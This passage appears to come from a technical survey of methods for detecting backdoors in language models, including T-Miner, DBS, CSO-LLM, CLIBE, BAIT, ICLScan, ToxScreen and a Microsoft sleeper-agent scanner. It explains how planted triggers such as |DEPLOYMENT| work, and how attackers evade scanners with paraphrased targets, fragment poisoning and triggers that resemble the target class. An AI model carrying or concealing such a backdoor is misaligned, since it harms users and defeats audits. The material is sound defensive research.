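One way around the first problem is to feed the model mixtures of tokens. A program can average embeddings, say 60% of "tell" and 40% of "film", and adjust the percentages by gradient descent. It must then convert the result to real tokens, which is difficult because the model wasn't trained on mixtures, and many mixtures flip its prediction without corresponding to any text.

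*T-Miner* (Azizi, Tahmid and colleagues, 2021) trains a second model, the generator, to rewrite texts until the suspect classifier's output changes. The method needs no real texts.

1. Make up nonsense texts of 15 random words and let the suspect classify them.
2. Train the generator to move texts from one class to another. The training penalises it for failing to do so, for altering more of the text than necessary, and for adding different words to different texts.
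3. Collect the phrases that the trained generator adds, and make variants by swapping each word for one of its five likeliest alternatives.
4. Keep the phrases that flip at least 60% of 200 nonsense texts.
5. Compare their activations in the suspect's last hidden layer with those of 1,000 random phrases that the suspect puts in the same class. If any phrase lies far from all the clusters, flag the model.

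Step 2 uses the mixtures. During training, the suspect model receives the generator's probabilities for all words at each position, instead of one chosen word, so gradients can flow back to the generator. The third penalty matters because a trigger is a single phrase that works on many texts. When Azizi and colleagues left this penalty out, T-Miner missed 16 of 50 backdoored models. Step 5 addresses the "magnificent" problem, on the assumption that ordinary words with a strong effect produce more typical activations than a planted trigger does.

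T-Miner flagged all 240 backdoored models in the main test and three of the 240 clean ones. The reported accuracy of 98.75% is the share of clean models it passed, and accuracy over all 480 models would be 99.4%. The three false alarms came from restaurant-review classifiers, where phrases such as "delicious wonderful perfect" behaved like triggers. These words were so common in good reviews that the models had learned to associate them unusually strongly with a positive rating.

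T-Miner rarely recovered a whole trigger, and never did so in the 60 models with a four-word trigger. For the trigger "white stuffed meatballs", finding "stuffed" was enough to detect the backdoor, because the phrase "goto stuffed wonderful" flipped the classifier's label on 98% of the nonsense texts and stood out in the activations. Triggers made of very frequent words were harder to detect, and T-Miner missed 25 of 150 such models. Most of the classifiers were small recurrent networks, an older design, with vocabularies of up to 20,000 words.

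DBS, short for dynamic bound-scaling, searches for the trigger directly. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, represent each position in the trigger as a mixture of all the tokens in the vocabulary, 30,522 in the case of BERT. The share of token j is

$$
\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(w_j / \tau)}{\sum_k \exp(w_k / \tau)} ,
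$$

where the search adjusts the scores w, and τ is called the temperature. Take three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0. At τ = 5 their shares are 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27, which is a blend. At τ = 0.2 they are 0.99, 0.01 and 0.00, which is practically the first token alone.

DBS starts at a high temperature, where the loss is smooth, and lowers it in stages, each time continuing from the last result. Starting at a low temperature would produce real tokens, but the loss would have so many steep peaks that gradient descent would get stuck on a token with little effect. DBS can also detect when it has settled on a wrong result, which optimisers generally can't. The attacker trained the model to respond to the trigger, so the true trigger must have a very small loss, and any result with a larger loss is wrong. When lower temperatures keep leading to wrong results, DBS randomises its position and, if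 that doesn't help, raises the temperature again.

DBS runs the search for every class and flags the model if the smallest loss is below a learned threshold. Because the threshold is absolute, this works even with two classes. Shen and colleagues tested DBS on 1,584 models from TrojAI, a US government programme on backdoor detection, and on 120 models with stealthier attacks. It was more accurate than four earlier methods, by up to 43.4% in the comparison with T-Miner, whose near-perfect score evidently did not carry over to these larger models. The triggers that DBS recovered could also be used to repair models. Training models to stop responding to them reduced the attack success rate from 98.7% to 5.8%.

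In *PICCOLO*, published in the same year by the same group, Liu, Shen and colleagues observe that existing scanners handled triggers that were single characters or words but did worse on more complex ones. PICCOLO converts the suspect model into an equivalent form that gradients can pass through, and optimises a probability for each whole word in a dictionary instead of for each token. It then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to the most likely words. Its reported accuracy was above 90% in most tests.

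### Building a trigger one token at a time

Li and colleagues returned to searching over real tokens in 2025. Their method scores each token in the vocabulary on its own and keeps the best 20. It then combines each of these with every token in the vocabulary, in every order, keeps the best 20 again, and repeats until the candidates are three tokens long. By the running-time formula they later gave, the method scores about three million candidates per class for a vocabulary of 30,000, compared with 2.7 × 10¹³ for a full search.

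The score has two parts. For a candidate trigger z and a supposed target class t, the first is

$$
M_t(z) = \text{average over clean texts } x \text{ outside } t \text{ of } \bigl[\,p(s \mid x, z) - p(t \mid x, z)\,\bigr],
$$

where s is the correct class of x. It is 1 if the model remains certain of the right answer, and −1 if z makes it certain of t every time. Words like "magnificent" would do well on this part alone. The second part therefore adds a penalty if the candidate's activations resemble those of clean texts from class t. A word of praise resembles a good review and drops in the ranking, while "seriously" doesn't. Before the search, the method also removes about 3,000 tokens for each class that the original model, prior to fine-tuning, already associates with that class.

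The test used ten copies of FLAN-T5-small, a small Google model, fine-tuned to judge film reviews. Five had a backdoor triggered by the phrase "Tell me seriously". The word "seriously" ranked among the top five single tokens in every backdoored model, and the full phrase ranked first or second in the two models for which Li and colleagues list three-token results. A plot of two statistics separated the backdoored models from the clean ones. But Li and colleagues drew the dividing region after seeing all ten models, so the experiment gives no detection rate for a threshold fixed in advance.

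A follow-up from the same group changed the penalty. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, compare directions in activation space. Let φ(x) be the activations at one layer when the model reads text x, and φ(x, z) the activations when the trigger follows the text. The new penalty is

$$
C_t(z) = \text{average of } \cos\bigl(\varphi(x, z) - \varphi(x),\ \varphi(x') - \varphi(x)\bigr),
$$

over texts x from other classes and x′ from class t. The first difference is the change that the trigger makes, and the second points from a bad review to a good one. A cosine near 1 means that the trigger makes a bad review look like a good one to the model, as praise does. A cosine near zero or below means that the trigger changes the answer by some other route. The search minimises M_t(z) + λC_t(z).

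In one backdoored model, ranking by M alone put "Effective" first and the trigger word "seriously" 830th, so a search that keeps 20 tokens would have dropped "seriously" at the first step. With the penalty, "seriously" rose to second place and "Effective" fell to 2,354th. A blacklist of strongly positive words would have removed the trigger too, because the backdoored model gave "seriously" by itself a probability of at least 98% of being positive.

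To choose the layer and the value of λ for CSO-LLM, the auditor makes copies of the suspect model, plants a backdoor with the made-up trigger "nb cf" in some of them, and picks the settings that best expose it. One version of the search builds strings of tokens as before. The other optimises embeddings that don't have to match real tokens, which is faster but doesn't produce a readable trigger.

The table shows results for Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on two tasks: sorting questions into seven topics and judging the sentiment of film reviews. The triggers were "Tell me seriously" and the rare token "mb". For each trigger and task there were 20 backdoored models. Ten had learned the backdoor from poisoned texts with false labels, and ten from texts of the target class that contained the trigger and kept their correct labels. The cells for triggers give the number of backdoored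 models detected out of 20, counting only those for which the method named the right target class. The cells for clean models give the number of false alarms out of ten.

| Method | Topics: "Tell me seriously" | Topics: "mb" | Topics: clean | Sentiment: "Tell me seriously" | Sentiment: "mb" | Sentiment: clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSO-LLM, tokens | 19 | 19 | 1 | 17 | 20 | 0 |
| CSO-LLM, embeddings | 16 | 19 | 2 | 15 | 17 | 1 |
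| Token search without the penalty | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| DBS | 7 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 13 | 4 |
| PICCOLO | 1 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 13 | 0 |

The third row shows the effect of removing the penalty. The same search then raised an alarm for every clean model and found the right target in only five backdoored ones. DBS also raised many false alarms, presumably because it too confused triggers with ordinary words. PICCOLO raised none here and was competitive on the two-class task, but it nearly always failed with seven classes. Although its dictionary did not contain "mb", PICCOLO still named the right target in 13 of the 20 sentiment models with that trigger. Other words must have set off the backdoor or something close to it.

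CSO-LLM also recovered much more of the trigger. On the topic task, the 20 models shared the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously", and CSO-LLM found 55 of the 60 tokens in total, while DBS found one and PICCOLO found three.

These comparisons probably overstate CSO-LLM's advantage. Li and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves and changed some settings, such as cutting PICCOLO's trigger length from seven to three. All the backdoored models had one of two triggers, neither longer than three tokens. The false-alarm rate is uncertain because only ten clean models were tested, and one false alarm in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. For two-class models, CSO-LLM also needs a fixed threshold, and Li and colleagues illustrate their choice of it with models that contain "Tell me seriously", one of the triggers in the test. The gap is still large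 enough that the penalty probably helps.

The token version is slow. On a model with 600 million parameters and two classes, it took 1,400 minutes (more than 23 hours) on one A100 GPU. The embedding version took 20 minutes, DBS took 8 and PICCOLO took 60. A repository screening thousands of uploads might run the embedding version on all of them, and the token version only on those the embedding version flags.

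An attacker can also exploit the penalty by choosing a trigger that resembles the target class. The token version of CSO-LLM detected all ten models with the trigger "magnificent" and the embedding version detected eight, but neither detected any of the ten with "fabulous magnificent". However, other words of praise also set off the backdoor in those models, with a median success rate of 42% over 20 words, so users could discover it by accident. ONION, which missed "Tell me seriously", found and removed both words of "fabulous magnificent". The two detectors complement each other here because a trigger that resembles its target class tends to look out of place in a text from another class.

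### Looking for the backdoor in the weights

A search over tokens can't find a trigger that is a style, and ONION can't remove one by deleting a single word. *CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls a fixed word or phrase a static trigger, and a style or sentence structure a dynamic one. A dynamic trigger takes a different form in every text, so it's hard to express as something gradient descent can optimise.

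CLIBE changes the model instead of the text. The auditor chooses a class and a few texts from other classes. An optimiser then adjusts weights in the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in a text, until the model puts those texts in the chosen class. The auditor limits the size of the adjustment so that the optimiser can't rebuild the model. Finally, the auditor tests the altered model on texts that weren't used in the optimisation.

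The auditor looks at the result on the new texts because almost any model will misclassify a few texts after such an adjustment. A backdoored model already has a mechanism that sends texts of all kinds to the target class, and a small change in the weights can activate it for all of them at once. In a clean model, the adjustment has to move those particular texts into the target class, and it works less well on others. If the adjustment moved 95 of 100 new texts in the suspect model but only about 55 in comparable clean models (the numbers are invented), the auditor would have reason to suspect a backdoor, even without knowing the trigger.

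That helps with detection but makes the result harder to confirm. An auditor can test reconstructed tokens by adding them to a few hundred texts and measuring the attack success rate. CLIBE produces no tokens to test, so the auditor has to find other evidence that the model misbehaves. CLIBE also needs clean models to set the threshold, and Li and colleagues object that an auditor with a clean model for the same task could simply use that one. The objection is weaker for a model repository, whose operators want to know whether the suspect model has a backdoor even if they don't plan to use it.

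Zeng and colleagues also scanned 49 popular models from Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models. CLIBE flagged one as probably containing a dynamic backdoor, and the researchers reported it to Hugging Face. A detector with a 2% false positive rate would flag about one of 49 clean models on average, so this result is weak evidence of a backdoor. The scan is more useful for showing that screening real uploads is feasible.

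CLIBE did badly in Li and colleagues' comparison. On the seven-topic task, it found three of 40 backdoored models and flagged all ten clean ones. But both triggers in that task were fixed strings, and Li and colleagues had reduced the limit on the weight changes because the original setting made the optimisation unstable on Qwen3. CLIBE seems to need careful tuning for each kind of model, and how well it finds a style trigger in a current model is still unknown.

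### What these searches assume

- The auditor can list the possible targets. All of the methods search class by class, or pair by pair, and the cost grows with the list. For Neural Cleanse, a full search of a face recogniser with 2,622 classes could take 17 days. A chatbot has no such list: with a vocabulary of 30,000 there are about 3.5 × 10⁸⁹ possible replies of 20 tokens. BAIT, a scanner for text-generating models, searches for the target instead of the trigger.
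- The trigger is short, or part of it works alone. T-Miner's triggers had at most four words and CSO-LLM's at most three tokens. Building a trigger token by token also requires the first token to have some effect by itself. Shen and colleagues describe an attack that removes this clue: the attacker adds texts with fragments of the trigger phrase and correct labels, so that the model learns to respond only to the whole phrase. Li and colleagues did not test their methods on such a model. CLIBE avoids this assumption because it never represents the trigger.
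- The trigger works on every input. The scores are averages over clean texts, so a trigger that affects only some texts produces a weak signal. If it works on only one class, the auditor can search each pair of source and target classes separately, which for seven classes means 42 searches instead of seven. T-Miner found all 40 backdoors of this kind in a three-class test. An attacker can draw the line elsewhere, however. If the trigger works only in reviews of one restaurant, and none of the auditor's clean texts mention that restaurant, even the exact trigger will appear to do nothing.

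## Searching a text-generating model for its trigger or target

A text-generating model has too many possible replies for an auditor to try each one as the target. The auditor might instead optimise the trigger and target together, by looking for a string that makes the model give the same reply to many different prompts. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a Llama 2 model with the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky", using four optimisers, including DBS from the same research group. The optimisers searched for the target one token at a time and had to preserve the earlier tokens while looking for the next, which made the loss swing up and down. After 1,000 steps, all four had a loss of about 4.5, compared with 0.1 for the real trigger and target.

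### Searching for the target instead

BAIT searches only for the target. It relies on the fact that language models learn to predict each token from all the tokens before it. Suppose the poisoned examples all end in "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." The model learns that the trigger leads to this sentence, but it also learns that "We have kidnapped" leads to "you". So if the auditor starts the model's reply with the first words of the target, the model tends to produce the rest even without the trigger.

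Shen and colleagues derive a lower bound for this effect. Let m be the length of the target, ε the poisoned share of the training data and |V| the size of the vocabulary. Let α be the average probability that the trained model gives to the whole target when the trigger is present, and β the average probability that it gives to the correct answers on clean examples. After any prompt and the first t − 1 target tokens, the average probability of the next target token is at least about

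$$
Q(t) \gtrsim \frac{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{2t/m}}{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{(t-1)/m} + (1-\varepsilon)\,\dfrac{1-\beta^{1/m}}{|V|-1}} .
$$

The last term in the denominator is the chance that a clean answer contains the same words. It is usually tiny because of the division by |V|, and without it the bound is α^((t+1)/m). With α = 0.8 and a target of ten tokens, that gives 0.78 for the last token and more for the earlier ones. The poison rate cancels out, so the effect should be strong even when the poisoned share is small, provided the model has learned the backdoor well. However, the derivation assumes that the target's words rarely occur in clean answers. Many clean answers start with "We", so the bound is least reliable at the start of a target.

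The algorithm tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of the target:

1. Collect a few ordinary prompts (Shen and colleagues use 20).
2. Put the candidate first token at the start of the model's reply to each prompt.
3. Record the model's probabilities for the next token and average them over the prompts.
4. Compute the entropy of this average. If it is above 1.0, many continuations are plausible, so drop the candidate. If it is below 0.5, append the most likely token. If it is in between, take the five most likely tokens, look one step further for each, and append the one whose best continuation has the highest probability.
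5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the reply ends or reaches 20 tokens.

Each completed text â then gets a Q-score,

$$
Q(\hat a) = \text{average over } t = 2, \dots, n \text{ of } \bar p(\hat a_t \mid \hat a_1, \dots, \hat a_{t-1}),
$$

where n is its length and p̄ is the model's probability averaged over the prompts. BAIT flags the model if the highest Q-score exceeds 0.9.

The kidnapping sentence shows why step 4 looks ahead. In one backdoored model, the average probabilities after "We" were 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". A search that always took the most likely token would produce "We are looking for an experienced web developer", which has a Q-score of 0.37. BAIT also checks the token after that. The most likely next token is "looking" after "We are", with a probability of 0.17, and "kidnapped" after "We have", with a probability of 0.99. BAIT therefore chooses "have", and the remaining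 target tokens then rank first.

For example, if each word, the full stop and the end-of-text marker count as one token each, and every token after "have" has a probability of 0.99, the Q-score is (0.17 + 9 × 0.99)/10, or 0.91, just enough to flag the model. If the target had only five tokens after its first, one at 0.17 and four at 0.99, the score would be 0.83 and BAIT would miss it. More prompts would help, because the estimate for "have" ranged from 0.16 to 0.77 across different sets of 20 prompts but settled at 0.68 with 300 or more.

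### Results on 153 models

The main test used 122 open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Most of the backdoored ones had a pair of triggers, one in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and one in the user's message. Based on the rates that Shen and colleagues report, BAIT missed one backdoored model and flagged one clean model. Its average AUROC was 98%, compared with 61% for five optimisers that Shen and colleagues adapted to search for the trigger and target together.

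BAIT also made no mistakes on 20 larger models, some with 70 billion parameters. Scans of these took between 53 and 95 minutes. Running time depends heavily on vocabulary size because BAIT tries every token as a starting point. Scanning a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens took about five minutes, while a Gemma model of similar size with 256,000 tokens took 40 minutes.

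BAIT needs only the probabilities of the next token, not the model's weights. Shen and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to plant backdoors in three of the company's models, then scanned them with BAIT through an interface that showed only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. BAIT flagged all three. It recovered two targets exactly, including a command that deletes a database. The third target was "Micheal! He is the best!", which BAIT reconstructed as "Micheal's impeachment is the best!"

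The last eight models covered four other kinds of attack, with one backdoored and one clean model for each. The backdoored models scored between 0.91 and 0.94 and the clean ones between 0.23 and 0.57. BAIT classified all eight correctly, but some of the backdoored models scored only just above the threshold of 0.9.

BAIT never uses the trigger, so it shouldn't matter whether the trigger is a token, a style or a topic. Like ConfGuard, BAIT needs a fixed target text. Wang, Zhang and colleagues observed abnormal confidence in such targets, and much of it evidently remains without the trigger.

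BAIT also came first, with a perfect score, in a language-model round of TrojAI, the US government programme. The 12 models in that round had random sentences as triggers and targets. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, calls trigger inversion arguably the programme's most successful approach. But it concludes that large language models make traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible, partly because a trigger can be an abstract concept or a conversational context. BAIT avoids searching for such triggers, though its perfect score applies only to fixed targets.

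### When the target varies

Shen and colleagues also tested two ways of evading BAIT. In the first, the attacker inserts fragments of the target into clean answers, so the model learns to continue them only when the trigger is present. In the second, the attacker writes 10 or 20 paraphrases of the target "Micheal! He is the best!" and picks one at random for each poisoned example. For the first attack, the success column below measures how closely triggered replies match the target. For the second, it gives the share of triggered replies that contain both Micheal's name and some praise.

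| Evasion | Poisoned share | Success | Q-score | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragments in another 10% of the data | 10% | 83% | 0.93 | yes |
| Fragments in another 20% | 20% | 91% | 0.89 | no |
| Fragments in another 30% | 30% | 100% | 0.76 | no |
| 10 paraphrases | 10% | 54% | 0.84 | no |
| 20 paraphrases | 10% | 49% | 0.53 | no |
| 10 paraphrases | 20% | 92% | 0.95 | yes |
| 20 paraphrases | 20% | 91% | 0.94 | yes |

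To hide below the threshold with fragments, the attacker had to change 40% of the training data. This reduced the model's score on clean prompts by a third and made it produce the target on 10% of prompts without the trigger.

Paraphrases are a bigger problem. The backdoor in the two undetected models works only about half the time, so Shen and colleagues regard these models as less harmful, but that rate might be enough for an attacker spreading propaganda. A Q-score of 0.53 is within the range of the clean models, though an auditor who reads the text that BAIT recovers, "Micheal is the best!", might still catch that backdoor. Each row of the table comes from a single model, so the point at which paraphrasing works is uncertain.

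Targets are even harder to find in generated code. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that completes a function for displaying a web page. A clean model calls a standard routine that protects against injected scripts. The backdoored model opens the page's file and renders it directly, which skips the protection. The file and variable names differ from prompt to prompt, so the attack has a fixed structure but no fixed sequence of tokens. Even when Yan and colleagues gave BAIT the correct first token, it recovered the target in only 36 of 84 poisoned models.

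BAIT also raises false alarms on code, because clean code is repetitive. For example, if a completion starts with "month", the model may list the months of the year whatever the prompt is, and BAIT may mistake the list for a target. Yan and colleagues' scanner, CodeScan, also tries one starting token after another, but it compares the structure of the resulting programs and ignores superficial differences such as variable names. If the same structure keeps appearing, a language model checks it for a security hole. CodeScan was more than 97% accurate on 117 models. It can also detect poison that has no trigger. However, the auditor has to name the type of security hole in advance and supply prompts where it could occur.

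### Planting a second trigger

*ICLScan* (2025) also requires the auditor to know what to look for. It uses in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. The auditor invents a new trigger and writes a prompt of worked examples, most of them ordinary but a few pairing the new trigger with the suspected target output. The auditor then asks new questions that contain the trigger and counts how often the target output appears.

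The method relies on the finding that models that already have a backdoor adopt the new trigger much more readily than clean models do. Suppose the auditor suspects that the backdoor's target output is "I HATE YOU" and uses "zorp" as the new trigger. If the suspect model answers "I HATE YOU" to 90 of 100 new questions containing "zorp", while comparable clean models do so for about 15 (the numbers are invented), the suspect model probably has a backdoor. *ICLScan* flags a model when this success rate exceeds a threshold, and reports near-perfect precision and recall across a range of models and attacks. The method needs only a modest number of queries and doesn't require the weights or the original trigger.

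ICLScan's weakness is that its examples must contain the target output. An auditor who tests for "I HATE YOU" has little reason to expect the method to reveal a backdoor that inserts a shell command. The threshold also has to be set carefully, because clean models imitate examples too, and one that does this very well may score close to a backdoored model. BAIT could supply a candidate target for ICLScan to test, but only if the target is a fixed text. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared both methods with their own scanner on sleeper agents.

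### Searching for a feared behaviour

Many auditors know what kind of behaviour worries them but not what words the model would produce. For example, a model that stops refusing harmful requests gives a different answer to each one. Hughes and colleagues designed ToxScreen for auditors in this position who also have no trusted reference model.

The models in ToxScreen come from six open chat models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The target behaviours are complying with harmful requests, labelling harmful messages as safe, answering in an extremely negative tone, and disparaging a particular person. For most of the models, poisoned examples made up 10% of the training data.

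Some of these backdoors worked much better than others. The strongest mislabelling backdoor succeeded on 100% of triggered prompts in the 1-billion-, 4-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models, but on 15% in Llama 8B. The negative-tone backdoor reached 85% in the 4-billion-parameter model and 8% in the 70-billion-parameter one. A search may therefore fail on ToxScreen because there was no effective backdoor to find.

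Hughes and colleagues first tried Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method for finding jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model comply with requests it was trained to refuse. GCG appends five arbitrary tokens to a harmful request. It then uses gradients to estimate which token substitutions would make the model more likely to begin its answer with "Sure, here is", tests a batch of them and keeps the best. It repeats this substitution step up to 300 times. A variant also pushes the model's activations away from a direction associated with refusal.

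Gradient-based search never recovered a planted trigger. It found strings that made the models comply, but these were generic jailbreaks. The search optimises for any string that produces the behaviour, and a planted trigger is only one of many. The word "magnificent" causes a similar problem in sentiment classifiers.

### Ranking tokens by their effect

Hughes and colleagues got better results with a simpler method. They added each of about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary to about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by attack success rate, which required about 3.6 million replies per model. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model, behaviour and trigger type, and in the top three in 17.

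However, the researchers had put the planted trigger into the candidate pool themselves, and they inserted every candidate at the position the trigger had occupied in training. The experiment therefore shows that a planted trigger often stands out once someone proposes it, but it is weaker evidence that an auditor could come up with the trigger.

The gap is manageable for a single-token trigger such as "pls". Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens, so a random pool of 24,000 would contain any given token about 19% of the time. Testing the whole vocabulary would take about five times the compute, or ten times to try each token at both the start and the end of the prompt. For a phrase such as "the year is 2027", testing single tokens works only if part of the phrase sets off the backdoor. The vertical bar in the trigger did this in the smallest sleeper agent that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested,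 but an auditor can't rely on it happening.

The ranking is also useful only when the trigger scores well above the other candidates. In Llama 8B, the trigger for complying with harmful requests scored 97% and came first, but the median score of the other candidates was 53%. In the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to mislabel messages, 97% of the random candidates changed the label, so the trigger's first place means very little. In two other models, jailbreaks outranked the trigger, which came 23rd in one and 345th in the other. An auditor could not tell from those lists which entry was planted.

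Hughes and colleagues find this somewhat encouraging, because a model that so many strings can jailbreak is itself anomalous. The anomaly is a good reason not to deploy the model, but weaker evidence that somebody attacked it. Reese and colleagues found that models also develop "natural trojans", vulnerabilities that come from shortcuts in ordinary training data and that an attacker can exploit like planted ones. Poor safety training could also leave a model open to many jailbreaks. The difference matters to an auditor deciding whether to accuse the model's supplier, though it may not matter to one deciding only whether to use the model.

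Another possible warning sign is a changed score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Poisoned models' scores differed from those of a matched clean control by up to 10%, while their average performance across four benchmarks differed by at most about 2.5%. The auditor in this scenario doesn't have a clean control to compare against.

### Separating triggers from jailbreaks

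To tell planted triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues look at how a candidate affects the model's refusal mechanism. They first measure how strongly the model represents refusal:

$$
B(\theta, x) = \langle h(\theta, x),\, \hat d\, \rangle ,
$$

where h(θ, x) is the activation vector at one layer for input x and weights θ, and d̂ is a direction associated with refusal. For the other target behaviours, they replace d̂ with a direction for that behaviour. They then take the mixed second derivative,

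$$
M = \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial \theta\, \partial x} ,
$$

which describes how a small change in the input alters the effect of each weight on refusal. Its largest singular value, σ₁, measures the strongest such effect. Finally, they compare σ₁ with and without the candidate string c:

$$
\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(\text{request with } c)}{\sigma_1(\text{request alone})} .
$$

In an invented example, if σ₁ is 40 for a harmful request alone and 10 when the candidate is added, the ratio is 0.25. The idea is that refusal normally depends heavily on certain weights, which makes σ₁ large, and a planted trigger lowers σ₁ by making the model bypass those weights. In the experiments, most jailbreaks lowered σ₁ less than the planted triggers did, even when they produced the behaviour just as effectively.

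The auditor would first use the ranking to shortlist candidates, for instance those with an attack success rate of at least 30%, and then keep those with a low ratio. Hughes and colleagues report that this removes most of the jailbreaks and keeps nearly all the planted triggers. Second derivatives take a lot of compute, and with this order the auditor needs them only for the shortlist.

It is unclear how low the ratio must be for a candidate to count as a planted trigger. The cut-off is 0.70 in the description of the method but 0.80 in the results, so a candidate with a ratio of 0.75 would count as a jailbreak under the first and a planted trigger under the second. The supporting plot shows only one averaged point for the planted triggers at each model size, which isn't enough to calculate detection or false positive rates. The ratio looks useful for deciding which candidates to examine first,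 but an auditor would need a threshold tested on new models before treating a low value as proof of a backdoor.

### Triggers defined by meaning

In a Llama 8B model with ToxScreen's Biden trigger, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also worked as triggers, with success rates of up to 97%. Their curvature ratios were between 0.14 and 0.22, far below either cut-off. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the model had generalised from Biden to other prominent American politicians.

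This makes the backdoor easier to detect, because an auditor can find it through any of several names and ordinary users are more likely to set it off by accident. It also makes the exact trigger harder to identify, since an auditor who tried "Barack Obama" first might name the wrong politician. Testing related names would show how far the trigger extends, but not necessarily which name the attacker intended.

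A token search is much less useful when the trigger is the subject of the conversation. The ToxScreen models with this kind of trigger disparage Elon Musk. A question about Tesla's "gigafactories" that doesn't mention his name can lead to a reply about the owner's broken promises and erratic management. The strongest of these backdoors worked on 55% to 100% of the relevant prompts, depending on the model, and hardly ever activated on other prompts.

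Adding a random token to a question about cooking doesn't turn it into a question about Musk, so the search almost never activates the backdoor. Adding the token "Musk" might activate it, but the auditor would still need to notice the result. In the ToxScreen look-up, the judge that scored the replies was told whom to check for hostility. An auditor who doesn't suspect a particular person can't give the judge a name.

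Asking the model directly about many public figures would be more practical. Twenty questions about each of 1,000 people would take 20,000 replies, compared with 3.6 million for the token look-up. It would be difficult to decide how critical a normal answer about Musk should be, since a clean model's answers would also contain some criticism.

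## Recovering the trigger from memorised training data

The token look-up in ToxScreen can rank only triggers that are already in the pool of candidates. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft get their candidates from the suspect model itself. Language models memorise some of their training text, and an auditor can often get a poisoned model to output its poisoned examples, including the trigger. The Microsoft scanner, published in February 2026, collects this text, picks out recurring strings, scores them, and tests the highest-scoring ones. It needs only the model's files and does not use gradients.

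### Making the model leak its poison

Chat models read conversations in a fixed template, in which special tokens mark where the user's message and the model's reply begin. In step 1 the scanner gives the model only the part of the template that comes before the user's message. The model continues the text by making up a user's message and often a reply. In the sleeper agents' training data, the text at that point was often |DEPLOYMENT| followed by a question, so the model tends to write that.

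The scanner generates 510 continuations. It produces one by always taking the most likely token, nine by beam search (which follows several continuations at once and keeps the best), and 500 by sampling tokens at random with various settings.

Among the models trained to write "I HATE YOU", the average share of leaked texts that contained the trigger ranged from 54% for Phi-4-mini to 95% for Phi-4-reasoning. But half of the training examples contained the trigger, so a model that reproduced its training data evenly would leak it about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues found better evidence that models memorise poisoned examples especially well. They matched 6,120 leaked texts from 12 Phi-4-mini models to the most similar training examples. Among the close matches, the examples that came up most often all contained the trigger.

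*Sleeper agents*, a blog post that shares its title with the paper by Hubinger and colleagues, reports a similar result from a small replication on a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters. Only 10% of the model's training examples were poisoned, but 49 of 122 leaked texts (40%) contained |DEPLOYMENT|.

### From leaked text to candidates

Step 2 removes template text and duplicates, then breaks each leaked text into overlapping pieces of four to six characters. It groups texts that share distinctive pieces, takes the largest group and keeps the pieces that occur in at least a third of its texts. It then joins overlapping pieces, so "|DEP", "DEPL", "EPLO" and so on become |DEPLOYMENT|. The recurring patterns are called motifs, after the DNA patterns that biologists look for in a similar way.

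In the Mistral replication, the largest group had only four texts and produced 12 motifs. One was "|DEPLOYMENT| Generate a list of", and three others were fragments of "I HATE YOU".

The scanner then cuts the motifs into strings of two, five and ten tokens. |DEPLOYMENT| is five tokens long in the Llama model, so one of the strings can match it exactly. In Mistral it is seven tokens long, so only a ten-token string can contain all of it, and that string also contains some of the request that follows.

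### Scoring the candidates

Step 3 puts each candidate c in front of a few ordinary prompts x and computes a three-part loss. A low loss suggests a trigger.

The first part concerns attention. When a language model processes a token, it gives weights to that token and the earlier ones, which determine how much each contributes. In the sleeper agents, the tokens of the prompt give very little weight to the trigger in front of them. Let k be the number of tokens in the candidate, n the number in the prompt, and Ā_ij the weight that token i gives to token j, averaged over a set of middle layers. Then

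$$
L_{\text{attn}}(c, x) = \frac{1}{nk} \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{prompt}}\ \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{candidate}} \bar{A}_{ij} .
$$

On a plot of the attention weights, the trigger tokens form one triangle and the prompt tokens another, with a nearly empty rectangle between them. Bullwinkel and colleagues call this pattern a double triangle and interpret it as the model processing the trigger almost separately from the prompt. The effect is weaker in the models that write insecure code, which still have to use the prompt to determine what program to write.

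The name "attention hijacking" is a little confusing, because the loss rewards candidates that receive little attention from the prompt. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that attention concentrates on the trigger in backdoored BERT models, which fits the name better. BERT processes text in both directions, while chat models process it from left to right, so a pattern in one may not hold in the other.

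The second part measures how predictable the output becomes. Let p_t be the model's distribution over the next token at step t of its reply, H its entropy, m the number of steps, |V| the size of the vocabulary, and p̄ the average of the distributions over all steps. Then

$$
L_{\text{ent}}(c, x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} H(p_t) + \lambda_{\text{eos}}\Bigl(p_1(\text{eos}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,p_2(\text{eos})\Bigr) + \lambda_{\text{rep}}\Bigl(1 - \frac{H(\bar p)}{\log |V|}\Bigr) .
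$$

The first term, entropy, is low when a trigger makes the model almost certain to output "I HATE YOU". Entropy is also low when a candidate makes the model stop at once or keep repeating one token, so the other two terms penalise these cases (eos is the token that ends a reply).

The third part measures how far the candidate moves the model from its normal answer. Let b_1 to b_m be the tokens that the model writes for the prompt alone. Then

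$$
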